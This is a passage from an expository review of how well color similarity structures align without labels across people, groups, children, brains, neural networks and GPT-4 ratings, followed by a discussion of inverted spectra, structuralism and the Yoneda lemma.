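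Very small values of ε can make the computation fail. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, found no usable setting for sets of nine colors. Above about 0.001, the plan spread every color evenly over all the others. Below it, the numbers became too small for the computer to represent, so the plan turned into zeros and the program reported a distance of zero. A search that keeps the lowest distance will select this failed plan. The threshold may be different for 93 colors, and a plan full of zeros could not have produced GPT-4's 91.4%. But the GPT study's range extends below 0.001, so anyone who repeats the analysis should check that the rows of the selected plan add up to the right amount.

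Xu and Kanan also ran the 93-color data through a solver without the entropy term. As they increased the number of random starts from 5 to 320, their measure of how far the matches lie from the right colors fell from 0.155 to 0.052. With 320 starts, no run mixed up large parts of the color space, but every run swapped at least one pair of nearly identical shades. This is independent evidence that the match doesn't depend on entropy regularization, and that too few random starts can make it look worse than it is.

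The results also depend on the rule for choosing among the runs. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, used GWOT to compare human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects with the internal representations of 27 image-processing networks. They ran the search 500 times per network and reported two plans, the one with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance (GWD) and the one with the highest matching rate. For most networks trained with labels or captions, the lowest-GWD plan matched objects no better than chance, although another plan from the same search matched around 10% of them. Large problems like this are especially hard to search, and *Scalable Unsupervised Alignment of Metric and Nonmetric Structures* describes the regularized approach as practical only for inputs of modest size.

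The same could have happened between typical and color-atypical people, where a plan with many more correct matches might have had a slightly higher GWD. Also reporting the plan with the most correct matches would help settle this, provided the analyst corrects for having used the labels to pick it. Takahashi and colleagues made this correction by simulating the choice of the best of 500 random plans.

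Even with that correction, a high rate for the best-matching plan is weaker evidence than a high rate for the lowest-GWD plan. The earlier circle of twelve hues has 24 plans that fit perfectly. A long enough search will find the one that matches every hue with itself, so the best-matching plan will score 100%, although the other 23 fit the distances equally well. Five hundred random plans would almost never do so well, so the result would look highly significant.

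### Stretched distances

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, while GWOT also depends on their sizes. Suppose three points have distances of 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding distances in a second set are 1, 4 and 9. The rank correlation is perfect. Dividing each set by its maximum gives 0.33, 0.67 and 1 in one set and 0.11, 0.44 and 1 in the other. The correct match then costs

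```
2/9 × (0.22² + 0.22² + 0²) ≈ 0.022
```

even though the second set is only a stretched version of the first. Scaling both tables to run from 0 to 1, as in the GPT study, corrects for a difference in units but not for this kind of bending.

In this example, the correct match is still the best one, and the next best scores 0.071. More generally, if two tables have exactly the same rank order, matching every color with itself fits at least as well as any other plan, because it pairs the longest distances with the longest and the shortest with the shortest. Stretching alone therefore raises the GWD without making a wrong plan fit better than the correct one.

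It can do harm in combination with other differences. Here are some of the distances among four colors, a, b, c and d, in two sets that disagree slightly about which of a and b is farther from d:

| | First set | Second set | Second set, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to c | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b to c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a to d | 6 | 6.8 | 46.2 |
| b to d | 6.8 | 6 | 36 |

With the original distances, matching every color with itself gives squared differences that add up to 1.28, and exchanging a and b gives 2, so the correct match has the lower total. When the distances are squared and each set is divided by its maximum, the correct match gives 0.12 and the exchange gives 0.09, so the exchange wins. Squaring widened the gap between the two long distances much more than the gap between the two short ones, so a small disagreement about d outweighed the agreement about c.

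The reported failures of the LAB and RGB color spaces are the results most vulnerable to this problem, because their distances were not on the rating scale that people and GPT-4 used. Converting the distances to that scale might raise the color spaces' matching rates considerably.

Histogram matching is one way to do this. The analyst sorts the distances in both tables, then replaces each distance in the second table with the distance of the same rank in the first. This changes the second table's values but preserves their ranking. In the three-point example, 1, 4 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3, and the mismatch between the tables drops to zero. Neither article describes using this step.

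Histogram matching removes every difference in how the distances are spread out, including real ones. In the earlier six-color example, the atypical structure differed from the typical one only in its short red–green axis, and the best plan swapped red and green with yellow and blue, with a mismatch of 0.95. After histogram matching, with tied distances sharing their average value, the mismatch is about 0.16 for the swap and about 0.5 for matching every color with itself. The wrong plan still has the smaller mismatch, but it now looks like a close fit, so analysts should report the GWD both before and after histogram matching.

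### The choice of colors

Some sets of colors make a unique match impossible. Xu and Kanan start from the theorem that if a relabeling leaves every distance within a set unchanged, combining it with any match leaves the mismatch unchanged too. This is because the relabeling only changes the order in which the same terms are added. Experimenters therefore can't distinguish the two matches by collecting more data or improving the search. Other researchers already knew this, but Xu and Kanan turn it into a test that experimenters can run before they collect any data.

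Their main example is a set of nine fully saturated hues from a brain-imaging dataset that Tsuchiya helped produce. In the HSV color model, hue is an angle around a cylinder, saturation is the distance from its axis and value (brightness) is the height. Nine evenly spaced hues with equal saturation and value therefore form a regular ring, as symmetric as the earlier circle of twelve. Xu and Kanan tried rings of 6 to 72 hues, and all had the same problem. Varying the saturation and value solved it, even with only nine colors.

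In simulations with noisy data from the ring, increasing the number of random starts from 5 to 320 barely changed how far the matches were from the right answer. With real people's judgments of the nine hues, the same increase raised the share of completely correct matches from 62% to 100%. People's color experiences, or at least their judgments, are less regular than the HSV model's cylinder. On Xu and Kanan's measure, rotating the ring worsens the fit by 0.26 in the human data, compared with at most 0.003 in the HSV model.

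Xu and Kanan measure the risk by finding the wrong relabeling that least distorts the distances between colors, counting only those that move at least half the colors by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. That distortion is exactly 0 for the nine hues under the HSV model and 0.33 for the 93 colors, so the nine hues are at greater risk. Counting every wrong relabeling would reverse this ranking. Using LAB distances, the smallest distortion would then be 0.0794 for the nine colors and only 0.0025 for the 93, because a large set contains many near-duplicates that can trade places with almost no effect on the distances.

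Xu and Kanan then tested whether a better choice of colors improves alignment in practice. They showed different sets of nine colors to 12 image-processing networks and recorded 93 internal representations. They split the units of each representation into two halves and matched the halves with each other, so they knew the right answer. With the ring of hues, 75% of the matches were badly wrong. The figure fell to 15% with nine random colors and to 2% with nine that they had chosen, using only standard color models, so that badly wrong matches would fit poorly.

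For the color study, this is mostly reassuring. The 93 colors vary in lightness and saturation as well as hue, so a large-scale mix-up should produce a large mismatch for people with typical vision. But 0.33 is only an upper limit on the smallest mismatch a damaging relabeling could produce, because nobody can check every relabeling of 93 colors. It also comes from color models designed for typical vision. For a structure with a short red–green axis, the smallest mismatch could be much lower, and Xu and Kanan don't calculate it.

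Their analysis also suggests that the 51% top-1 rate isn't a fixed property of human color vision, because it depends on how many near-duplicate colors the set contains. Dropping one color from each pair of very similar shades would probably raise the rate, even if people's experiences and the quality of their ratings stayed the same.

### Why the same correlation can give different matches

In simulations for the color study, Kawakita and colleagues created pairs of structures. In each pair, the two tables correlated at about 0.7, but some pairs aligned almost perfectly and others only at chance level. The correlation of 0.66 between the illustrated typical and color-atypical groups therefore didn't determine whether they would align.

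Random errors tend to cancel out over many colors, while systematic differences add up. Suppose the distances in a table of 93 colors have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a second table is a copy with independent errors of the same standard deviation. The correlation between the two tables is about 0.71. If two colors' distances to each of the other 91 differ by 1, the advantage of matching the two correctly over swapping them is a sum over those 91 colors. On a convenient scale, it averages 91, with a typical error of about 20, so the swap almost never scores higher. If the distances differ by only 0.2, the average advantage is 3.6 and the typical error is 4, so the swap scores higher nearly one time in five. Random noise at this level therefore mostly confuses neighboring shades.

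The six-color example has a similar correlation (0.73), but all the disagreement comes from one short axis. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the changes all favor the same wrong plan.

Takahashi and colleagues found a similar gap between correlation and matching accuracy in real data. Networks trained on labeled images, and most of those trained on unlabeled ones, had correlations of around 0.4 with human judgments of objects. Some label-trained networks matched about 10% of the 1,854 objects, while none of the networks trained without labels beat chance, which is about 0.05%. Networks trained on images with captions had only slightly higher correlations, around 0.5, but the best matched about 20% of the objects.

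The gap also appeared for broad categories such as animals, tools and vehicles. The best caption-trained networks matched about half the objects to the right category, while the networks trained without labels stayed at the chance level of around 15%. But when Takahashi and colleagues sorted the representations into clusters, most of the networks trained without labels grouped objects into human-like categories nearly as well as the label-trained ones. A network can therefore group animals together and tools together but still fail to align, if it arranges the groups so differently from people that a search without labels can't match them correctly.

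### Symmetry of judgments, equal weights and chance

The color study gives each pair of colors a single distance, whichever color comes first. Some models of similarity let the order matter by using mathematics from quantum theory, which doesn't imply that the brain relies on quantum physics. Epping, Fisher, Tsuchiya and colleagues published one for color judgments in 2023. In a simple version of such a model, a person's state of mind is an arrow and each color is a line. To compare two colors, the model projects the arrow onto the first color's line, projects the result onto the second's, and squares the length of the final projection.

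The order of the projections can change the similarity. If the arrow points at 20 degrees and the lines lie at 0 and 60 degrees, the similarity is 0.22 in one order and 0.15 in the other. In the color study, the two discs appeared at the same time and in random positions, so there was no first or second color, and any such effect should have averaged out. Studies that show colors one after the other could keep a separate value for each order. The GWOT formula could use both values, and a difference between them might help rule out mirror-image matches.

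Because every color has the same weight, the plan also has to match each one in full, even if it has no good counterpart. A red and a green that look the same to a severe dichromat must still get separate partners. Forcing these matches could also spoil those of yellows and blues. Unbalanced versions of the method relax this requirement, and Thual and colleagues used one in 2022 to align individual brains. Nobody appears to have tried this on the color data. It might recover more correct matches between typical and color-atypical people, but the analyst would have to decide how much of each structure the plan may leave out.

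The chance level is less of a concern in the color studies. In the emotion study, Asanuma and colleagues found that shuffled data gave matching rates about six times the 0.18% expected from guessing, probably because any weight on the same clip counted as a match. The color studies count only the strongest match. If the labels carry no information, that match is right one time in 93 on average, whatever the plan.

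For claims about individual shades, a stricter test than using random plans would be to keep the real plan and shuffle the labels only within each color family, so that reds swap with reds and greens with greens. The difference between the real and shuffled matching rates would measure how much information the judgments contain beyond color family.

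## Does the shared structure hold for individuals, for children and in the brain?

Studies of individuals, language groups, children and brain responses have compared colors under their usual labels. They suggest that most people's color structures are broadly alike, but some differences between individuals are real. Nobody appears to have published a label-free match between two individuals' structures, or between children's and adults'.

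### How groups can match when their members don't

A quarter of the people in two groups could have swapped colors without preventing a match, as an earlier example showed, because both groups contain the same mixture. An even split can be just as hard to detect. Suppose half of all people judge three colors in one way and half in another:

| Pair | First kind of person | Second kind of person | Average of an even mixture |
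|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Orange–green | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Red–green | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |

Any two groups with equal numbers of both kinds have the average distances shown in the last column. Those three distances all differ, so a search without labels matches every color with itself, and the mismatch is zero.

Two people of different kinds don't align. Matching their colors by the usual labels gives a mismatch of 6.67, and swapping orange and green lowers it to 3.11, the best of the six possible matchings. The average also fits neither kind of person, because it places red and green only slightly further apart than the other pairs, while they are the most different pair for the first kind and the most similar pair for the second.

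Some mixtures would have spoiled the match between groups. If the second kind of person had the first kind's structure with orange and green exchanged, her distances would be 7, 5 and 3. In an even mixture, the average distance for every pair would then be 5, and the search could match the colors only by chance. The successful match between typical groups is therefore evidence against an even split between two kinds of people whose structures differ only by an exchange of colors, at least when the exchanged colors are clearly different. It is much weaker evidence against a small minority with exchanged colors, or against differences that leave the average structure with a distinctive shape.

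### What it would take to match two people

Kawakita and colleagues roughly estimate that each person would need to make more than 4,000 similarity judgments. That is nearly one for every possible pair of 93 colors, and far more than any of their participants made.

The estimate comes from the tests with smaller groups, and one person's judgments may behave differently from a group's. Pooled ratings vary partly because people and their screens differ. Testing a single participant in a laboratory would remove both sources of variation, so fewer judgments might be enough. But groups that supplied 4,800 ratings didn't align clearly in every draw, and someone who spends hours comparing colors may get tired or change how she uses the scale.

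One pass through all 4,278 pairs of different colors would take about three and a half hours at three seconds per judgment. A proper test needs at least two passes per person, on different days, so that researchers can match each person with herself as a positive control. If Anna's two sets of judgments matched each other for 60% of colors but matched Ben's for only 10%, the difference between Anna and Ben would be hard to attribute to noise.

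A smaller set of colors would make this much easier, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of colors. Thirty colors make 435 pairs, so a participant could judge every pair three times by giving 1,305 answers. The colors would need to be chosen carefully, since Xu and Kanan found that evenly spaced hues can make a unique match impossible.

Kawakita and colleagues said they planned to collect judgments of all the pairs from individual participants. In October 2025, Tsuchiya still listed work on individuals as ongoing or future, naming Togashi first among the researchers, and no published version seems to have appeared. Confirming the reports of people with intermediate color structures would also require this kind of evidence.

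### Reliable differences between individuals

The most direct evidence on individuals comes from Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*. They had participants judge the similarity of 58 colors, three at a time. In a common version of this task, the participant sees a reference color and chooses which of two others is more like it. Zimnicki and Rogers then built a separate three-dimensional embedding from each participant's answers.

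A three-dimensional embedding of 58 colors has only 174 coordinates, so one person can estimate it by judging far fewer than the 30,856 possible triples of colors.

Zimnicki and Rogers then tested how well each embedding predicted answers they had not used to build it. A participant's own embedding predicted her answers better than other participants' embeddings did (p < 0.0001). It also did better than CIELAB, the standard color space that the GPT study used for comparison (p < 0.0005). If all participants had shared one structure and differed only because of careless answers, a person's own embedding should have had no advantage over other people's.

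The small p-values mean chance is unlikely to explain the advantage, but they don't measure its size. With enough answers, even a slight difference between people can produce a very small p-value. Two people could therefore differ reliably and still match on nearly every color.

The personal embeddings also fell into two clusters. In one, the colors formed more distinct categories, and in the other they were spread more continuously. For example, given a clear green, a blue-green and a clear blue, someone with a strongly categorical structure might place the blue-green very close to either the green or the blue, while someone with a continuous structure would place it near the middle.

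These clusters could reflect different experiences or different ways of doing the task. If participants only chose between colors, their habits with a numerical scale can't explain the clusters, but silent naming could. A participant who names each color before choosing would tend to put two greens together, even if one looked almost as close to a blue. Repeating the task while participants say an unrelated word aloud, which makes silent naming harder, would help separate the two explanations. If the categorical cluster shrank, naming would be the more likely cause.

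This comparison was supervised, but the same data would suit a label-free test because every personal embedding covers all 58 colors. People in the categorical cluster might be harder to match shade by shade, because shades within a tight category have similar distances to the other colors.

The color study's data allow a rougher version of the same test without new participants. Each typical participant rated the same pairs twice, so an analyst could check whether a person's first ratings predict their second ratings better than other people's ratings of those pairs do. Differences in how people use the scale could produce some advantage, so the analyst should first adjust each person's ratings to the same average and spread. This would measure individual differences under the usual labels, but 162 pairs are too few to match one participant's 93 colors with another's.

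People who agree about a familiar color may disagree about similar ones. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* gives the example of two people, Wy and Zed, who both judge 500-nanometer light to be unique green, meaning green with no trace of blue or yellow. They can still disagree about whether light at 490 or 510 nanometers is greener. Differences in the number of cones of each type, in the pigments that filter light inside the eye, and in past visual experience could all contribute.

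With only these three lights, label-free alignment could match the wrong colors. If Wy's distances from unique green to the bluer and yellower lights are 1 and 2, and Zed's are 2 and 1, the best match pairs Wy's bluer green with Zed's yellower one. Including other colors can correct this mistake. For example, a clear blue should be closer to the bluer green for both people, which would help identify the bluer green in each person's data.

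### Speakers of different languages

Language could produce some of the differences between people. Researchers compared Chinese and English speakers to find out how large individual differences in color similarity are and whether they recur in unrelated languages. A pattern found in both groups would be hard to attribute to the vocabulary of either language. These questions don't require label-free alignment because they concern agreement about known colors.

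He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Language and Color Perception*, tested a more specific effect of vocabulary. Mongolian has separate words for light blue and dark blue, while Chinese uses one word for both. Both languages use one word for light and dark green. If vocabulary affects how people compare colors, Mongolian and Chinese speakers should differ more on blues than on greens.

The researchers used a visual search task and a free sorting task, in which people grouped colors however they chose. They concluded that both universal influences and the speaker's language play a part. Their comparison was also supervised.

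Two language groups could still align if the effect were limited to the blues. Moving light and dark blue further apart would change the distance between them much more than their distances to most reds and yellows, so the search might still match every color correctly, with a slightly higher mismatch between the two groups' distances. Kawakita and colleagues' participants spoke English, so we can't tell from their data how large this effect would be among the 93 colors.

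### Children and adults

Children's use of color names changes considerably as they grow up, so comparing children with adults is a useful way to test whether similarity judgments merely reflect what people know about words. In March 2025, Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, including Tsuchiya, published a comparison of Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults.

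Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* reports that participants rated the similarity of pairs drawn from nine colors on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". The researchers designed a touch-panel version that required very little language. Whether participants took the test online or in person, on a computer or a touch screen, had little influence on the results.

The color structures were very similar across ages and between the two countries. Moriguchi said the consistency was surprising because children's understanding and use of color names change so much. This is evidence that the judgments don't depend entirely on mastering color words, although even a three-year-old may know several.

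The result is less certain for the youngest children. Only about half of the three-year-olds completed the touch-panel task and gave reliable answers. Those who succeeded may have been more mature than the others, so their structure might not be typical of three-year-olds.

Moriguchi and colleagues used a supervised comparison, correlating each participant's ratings with the average adult ratings, and found that agreement increased with age. They also tested each color pair separately and found that the ratings of some pairs, including red and blue, changed as children got older. They interpreted these changes as signs that children were developing color categories and a distinction between warm and cool colors.

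Bosten and Franklin showed that noise alone could produce the same changes. They simulated children by making the answers of randomly chosen adults less reliable. A simulated three-year-old answered at random for 20% of the pairs of different colors, and a simulated twelve-year-old for 5%. Bosten and Franklin also added random variation to the ratings, with more at younger ages. The simulation reproduced the age differences.

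The four-point scale makes this possible. Suppose 1 means least similar and every adult rates red and blue as 1. Random answers average 2.5, so children who answer at random 20% of the time will have an average rating of

```
0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3
```

With 5% random answers, the average is only 1.075. Careless answers alone make the younger children seem to find red and blue more alike. Errors can't push a rating below 1, so none offset the errors that raise the average.

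The simulation removes the reason for preferring a developmental explanation, unless a more reliable task finds the same changes, but it doesn't prove that noise caused the differences in the real children. Moriguchi's team maintained in a published reply that children's structure is similar to adults', a separate claim that fits the simulation well.

Random answers weaken that broader claim less. If children answer 20% of all pairs at random, every average moves one-fifth of the way toward 2.5. The averages for the most and least similar pairs move closer together, but with enough children the order of the pairs stays the same. As with the stretched tables earlier, this change by itself doesn't alter which one-to-one matching fits best.

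Bosten and Franklin's other objection applies to the similarities as well as the differences. They point out that basic color signals early in the visual system can account well for the structures derived from similarity ratings. Color processing continues along the pathways from the eye and across several areas of the cortex, and a change at any of these levels could affect the ratings. The agreement between children and adults therefore can't be attributed to color experience alone.

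Testing this agreement without labels should be easy. Nine colors have 362,880 one-to-one matchings, so a computer could check them all and be sure of finding the best one. Nine colors also make only 36 pairs, few enough for a single child to rate. An analyst could match each child's ratings with the adult average, and perhaps with those of other individual children.

Matching would be difficult because the ratings are coarse. With only four possible answers for 36 pairs, many pairs must have the same rating, so several matchings may fit equally well. Averaging the ratings of many children would break most of these ties but would bring back the problem of mixed groups. A successful match would also cover only nine colors, a much coarser set than the one Kawakita and colleagues used. Kyoto University acknowledges that studies with more colors and more varied cultures are needed.

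### Brain responses

Brain recordings avoid the problems of rating scales and verbal reports, but they relate less directly to experience. In 2025, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels reported that they could predict the color a person was seeing from other people's brain responses to colors. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they recorded activity across the brain's visual areas while 15 people looked at shades of red, green and yellow.

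To make the predictions, the researchers needed labels showing which color had produced each response in the people whose data they used for training. They also relied on activity in one brain corresponding to activity in another, instead of deriving that correspondence from the relations among the colors. The result is therefore evidence that people share some color responses, but it doesn't test whether relations alone can identify the colors.

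Still, it provides evidence that group averages of judgments can't. The predictions were about the color an individual was seeing, so averaging could not hide complete disagreement between individuals. A common vocabulary or a shared way of using a rating scale also could not directly create the agreement.

Predicting broad color groups requires less than matching whole structures. A prediction can succeed if a person's response to red looks more like other people's responses to red than those people's responses to green or yellow. Two people could meet that requirement and still differ in how similar their responses to orange and pink are. The brain activity could also contain information about color that doesn't contribute to experience. Bartels said the findings can't show how it feels to see red.

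In Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others*, Bartels also explained that color perception includes a calculation about the light falling on a scene, and that people's brains sometimes make this calculation differently. His example was a 2015 photograph of a striped dress that looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. Such disagreements depend on context, so they are compatible with a shared response to simple color stimuli.

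Researchers could use Hirao and colleagues' 2025 imaging dataset, which covers nine colors, to compare brain responses with similarity judgments. They would measure how much the activity patterns differ for each pair of colors, then match a table of these differences to a table of judgments. The dataset alone doesn't establish a label-free match. If its colors form an evenly spaced ring of hues, the symmetry that Xu and Kanan described could prevent such a match, however good the recordings are.

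In the longer term, Tsuchiya plans to compare the structure of experience with causal structure, meaning the way the parts of a brain affect one another. There are two routes from Anna's color judgments to Ben's. One matches their judgments directly. The other goes from Anna's judgments to the causal structure in her brain, then to the one in Ben's brain, and finally to Ben's judgments. Tsuchiya asks whether both routes take each of Anna's colors to the same color in Ben's structure. If they do, the diagram of these routes "commutes", in mathematical terms.

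That test would be hard to pass with present accuracy. If each of the three steps on the longer route matched half the colors correctly and the errors were independent, about one color in eight would be matched correctly at all three. The two routes could therefore disagree about most colors even if the underlying structures were the same. Researchers would first need much more reliable matches between individual people, and between a person's judgments and that person's brain.

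## If two color structures match, are the experiences the same?

Two people whose color structures match don't necessarily have the same experiences. Their experiences probably don't differ in any way that would noticeably change the similarities they report. But they might still differ in a way that leaves every similarity unchanged, though philosophers disagree about whether such a difference is possible. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences, but write that for it to be sufficient, "other conditions may also need to be met".

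### What a label-free match adds to a correlation

When a label-free match succeeds, the search has found no pairing that preserves the distances better than pairing each color with the same color in the other structure. A high correlation doesn't show this. The match is good evidence that, at the precision of the data, no large rearrangement of the colors leaves the distances almost unchanged. Neighboring shades could still be swapped, since typical groups matched only about half the colors exactly.

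The lack of near-symmetry matters to structuralists, who hold that an experience's relations to other experiences wholly or partly fix its quality. Suppose red and green could trade places without changing any distance, like the two ends in the symmetric three-point example. The two experiences would still differ, so position alone could not make one red and the other green. A perfectly symmetric color space would therefore be a counterexample to strict structuralism, but the matches between typical groups suggest that real color judgments don't have that symmetry.

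### Which inversions would show up?

An inverted spectrum shows up in similarity judgments only if it changes the distances. Take the typical structure from the earlier six-color example, with red and green 3 units from the center, yellow and blue 2, and white and black 4. Now move yellow 2 units toward white and blue 2 units toward black, because the purest yellows are light and the purest blues are dark. These are the mismatches for four exchanges:

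| Exchange | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Yellow with blue | 2.72 |
| Red with green | 0 |
| Yellow with blue, and white with black | 0 |
| All three pairs | 0 |

Someone whose experiences of yellow and blue were swapped would rate white and yellow 6.3 apart instead of 2.8. A label-free search would match her yellow disc to other people's blue disc, which would reveal the swap.

The other three exchanges leave every distance unchanged. Palmer thought these three might go undetected, depending on which color categories matter. A dark orange, for example, looks brown, which most people treat as a separate color, while a dark yellowish green still looks green. If people therefore judge orange to be less like its darker shades than yellowish green is like its own, exchanging reds with greens would change the distances after all.

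An experimenter can't rule out these exchanges by choosing an asymmetric set of colors. Suppose the set also includes orange, halfway between red and yellow. Swapping red and green now produces a mismatch of 0.58, and only one matching fits perfectly. But imagine a person whose experiences mirror everyone else's. A red disc gives her the experience that others have of green, and an orange disc gives her the experience that others have of lime, halfway between green and yellow. Lime is exactly as far from green as orange is from red, so her ratings are the same as everyone else's. The search pairs every disc with itself, although three of her seven experiences are different.

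Adding a lime disc to the set would expose the symmetry, because two matchings would then fit perfectly. The 93 colors are a better test than this small set because they cover much of color space. If that space were symmetric, most of them would have a near mirror image in the set. The successful matches between typical groups are therefore evidence against a symmetry of color space as a whole, but gaps between the 93 colors could still hide one. Even in a symmetric space, the correct matching would fit slightly better than a mirrored one if the set contained only approximate mirror images.

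In another kind of inversion, someone's color experiences might all be unlike anyone else's, rather than swapped with each other, but still have the same pattern of similarities. Testing more colors, collecting more ratings and improving the search could not reveal this difference, because all the relations would be the same.

### The case for structuralism

Structuralists doubt that two color experiences could still differ once all their relations are the same. Tsuchiya and Saigo hypothesize that the essence of a color experience lies in its relations to other colors, so there would be no color experience without the whole set of relations. They point out that no clinical report describes a patient who lost red but kept the other colors. Brain damage that causes color blindness removes all color from part of the visual field, whereas people often forget a single word or concept. If each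 color experience were independent of the others, we might expect an injury to occasionally remove just one.

The clinical evidence is weaker than it looks because the anatomy of the visual system could explain it equally well. Cells that compare the responses of different cones contribute to many colors at once, so damage to them would affect many colors even if each color's quality were independent of the others. Tsuchiya and Saigo acknowledge that anatomy is a hint, but argue that it doesn't explain at a theoretical level why colors and concepts differ in this way.

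Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) make a second argument in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. They note that neuroscience, psychophysics and phenomenology all identify experiences by how they resemble and differ from other experiences. They conclude that this leads to holism, the view that no experience has its character independently of the rest. They use this idea to distinguish brain activity that merely accompanies an experience from activity more deeply connected to it, which should have a structure that corresponds to the structure of the experiences.

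Lyre's *Neurophenomenal structuralism* develops this into a research program that treats specific experiences as "strictly relational affairs". He proposes that the brain organizes itself into maps, and that a homomorphism connects the structure of these maps to the structure of experience. A homomorphism preserves relations but can map several items to one, so two different patterns of brain activity could correspond to the same shade of red.

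Lyre also faces a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Newman showed that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members. For example, we could paint the names of the 93 colors on 93 pebbles and define the "distance" between two pebbles as the average rating people gave that pair of colors. The pebbles would then have the same structure as human color judgments. Saying that something has a certain structure therefore tells us almost nothing unless we also say which relation produces it. Lyre's answer for the brain is to count only relations in space and time, such as which cells lie near each other and which fire together.

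In the color study, the relation is how different two colors look to a person. This avoids Newman's problem as long as both people mean the same thing by "looks different." If one person rates how different the colors look and another rates how different their names are, a match between their tables is more like the match with the pebbles.

A map of similarities can describe experience without being all there is to it, so researchers can study structure without accepting metaphysical structuralism, the wider claim that structure is all there is. Negro (2025) opposes this claim in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*. Johannes Kleiner, who sees early signs of a "structural turn" in consciousness science, has warned against misunderstanding the metaphysical premises of structural research. Closer to Truth describes Tsuchiya's approach as more a methodology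 than a theory of consciousness. That description fits the color study, but Tsuchiya and Saigo's hypothesis about the essence of color experience goes further.

### What the Yoneda lemma can contribute

The Yoneda lemma provides the mathematical support for that hypothesis. It states that objects in a category are equivalent if all their relations within it are. For a table of distances, the proof is short. Suppose crimson and red are equally far from every color in the table, including red. Red is at distance 0 from red, so crimson must be too, which makes them the same color in the table.

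The proof works only because we already know which column of the table is red. In the theorem, we compare two colors by their relations to the same known set of colors, but in a label-free match between two people, we don't know which of one person's colors correspond to the other's. In the symmetric three-point example, we can use the theorem to tell the two ends apart, because one end is at distance 0 from itself and distance 2 from the other, but a search without labels can still swap them. Relations can identify a color across two people only if the structure has no symmetry, which the Yoneda lemma doesn't guarantee. The evidence that color structure has no symmetry comes from the experiment.

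The theorem also applies only if the similarity judgments form a category, which they don't always do. Tsuchiya and Saigo's simplest example contains a red sunset, a red crayon and a red wine, with an arrow between any two whose colors are nearly indistinguishable. Arrows in a category must compose, so if there is an arrow from the sunset to the crayon and another from the crayon to the wine, there must also be one from the sunset to the wine. That is plausible for three similar reds. Composition fails in an example from Le (2025), *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, where green is similar to turquoise and turquoise is similar to blue, but green is not similar to blue. Le concludes that the theorem works for a relation between two objects only if every object is related to itself and the relation carries over along such chains.

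Graded distances avoid the problem with turquoise, but they must meet two conditions. Every color must be at distance 0 from itself, and the direct distance between two colors can't be longer than a detour through a third. Average ratings of 1 for green and turquoise, 1 for turquoise and blue, and 5 for green and blue would break the second condition. The color study's fitted distances always meet both conditions because they are distances between points in space. Raw average ratings, like those in the GPT study, may not.

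Le ends with a more basic question: "What if qualia does not constitute a category?" The category theorist Matteo Capucci is blunter in *No, the Yoneda lemma doesn't solve the problem of qualia* (2023), warning that category theory is "very prone to cargo-culting" and that many people misunderstand the Yoneda lemma in particular.

### Is one table of similarities enough?

Even when the lemma applies, its conclusion covers only the relations in the table. Two colors with identical similarity ratings might still differ in a way that nobody asked about. Tsuchiya and Saigo allow for many kinds of arrows between the same two objects. For example, an apple and a berry might be nearly indistinguishable in color but not in sourness. They note that very few experiments have measured more than one kind of relation, and that the lemma's results are never surprising when there is only one.

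Kawakita and colleagues agree that a single table is limited. They suggest adding comparisons across the senses, such as how similar a musical tone is to a color, reasoning that more relations identify an experience more uniquely. In *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a reply to Palmer, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick similarly argued that the nature of color experience depends on relations outside color space as well as inside it. Le describes asking a person several questions about each pair of colors, such as how cold one is compared with the other, and combining the answers into a single structure that keeps these relations together.

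Warmth ratings could break a symmetry between red and green, because people call reds warm and greens cool. But they would reveal an inversion only if the warmth came from the experience itself. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped would still have learned that glowing coals are hot. If that is why she calls their color warm, she will rate red discs as warm, like everyone else. Associations learned from objects stay with the objects when the experiences are swapped. To detect an inversion, an experimenter would need a relation that comes from the quality of the color experience, and it is hard to know which relations do.

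### What lies beyond the relations?

Palmer saw no reason to assume that experience consists only of relations. His isomorphism constraint limits what behavior can reveal, and objective knowledge of another person's experience seemed impossible to him. He was more hopeful about biological interventions within one person. If a treatment changed how colors looked to someone, she could compare her new experiences with the ones she remembered, but nobody can compare two people's experiences this way.

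The philosopher Ned Block went further in 1978, in a paper that *A Role for Qualia* cites for both inverted and absent qualia. Qualia are absent when a system works like a conscious mind but has no experience. Block imagined giving everyone in China a radio and having each person do the job of a small part of a mind, so that together they controlled an artificial body exactly as a human mind would. The body would give the same answers as a person, including about how similar colors are. Block doubted that the system as a whole would experience anything. If he is right, even a perfect match in judgments can't show that both systems have experiences.

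Harrison (1999) argues in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint* that it isn't logically possible for two sets of experiences to differ in quality while having all the same relations, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. Such a case is certainly hard to describe. If we say that another person's red is colder or duller than ours, we are stating a relation, and the relations are supposed to be the same. But to reach his conclusion, we must also assume that every real difference in experience can be specified. People like Palmer, who think experience has an aspect that nobody can communicate, have no reason to accept that assumption.

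Keith Allen objects to the news coverage, which presented the study as evidence that people share the same color experiences. In the IAI commentary, he describes the team's hypothesis as having two parts: experiences with the same structure are identical, and experiences with different structures are different. Kawakita and colleagues accept only the second part, so they claim less than the coverage did.

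On Allen's view, a match is still informative. He argues that one difference in a structure changes relations throughout it, so two people who saw only red differently should not match exactly. But according to the summary of his argument, they could see every color differently and still have the same structure. If two people matched exactly, then either their experiences would be the same throughout or they would differ in a way that preserves all the relations. With real data, small local differences also remain possible.

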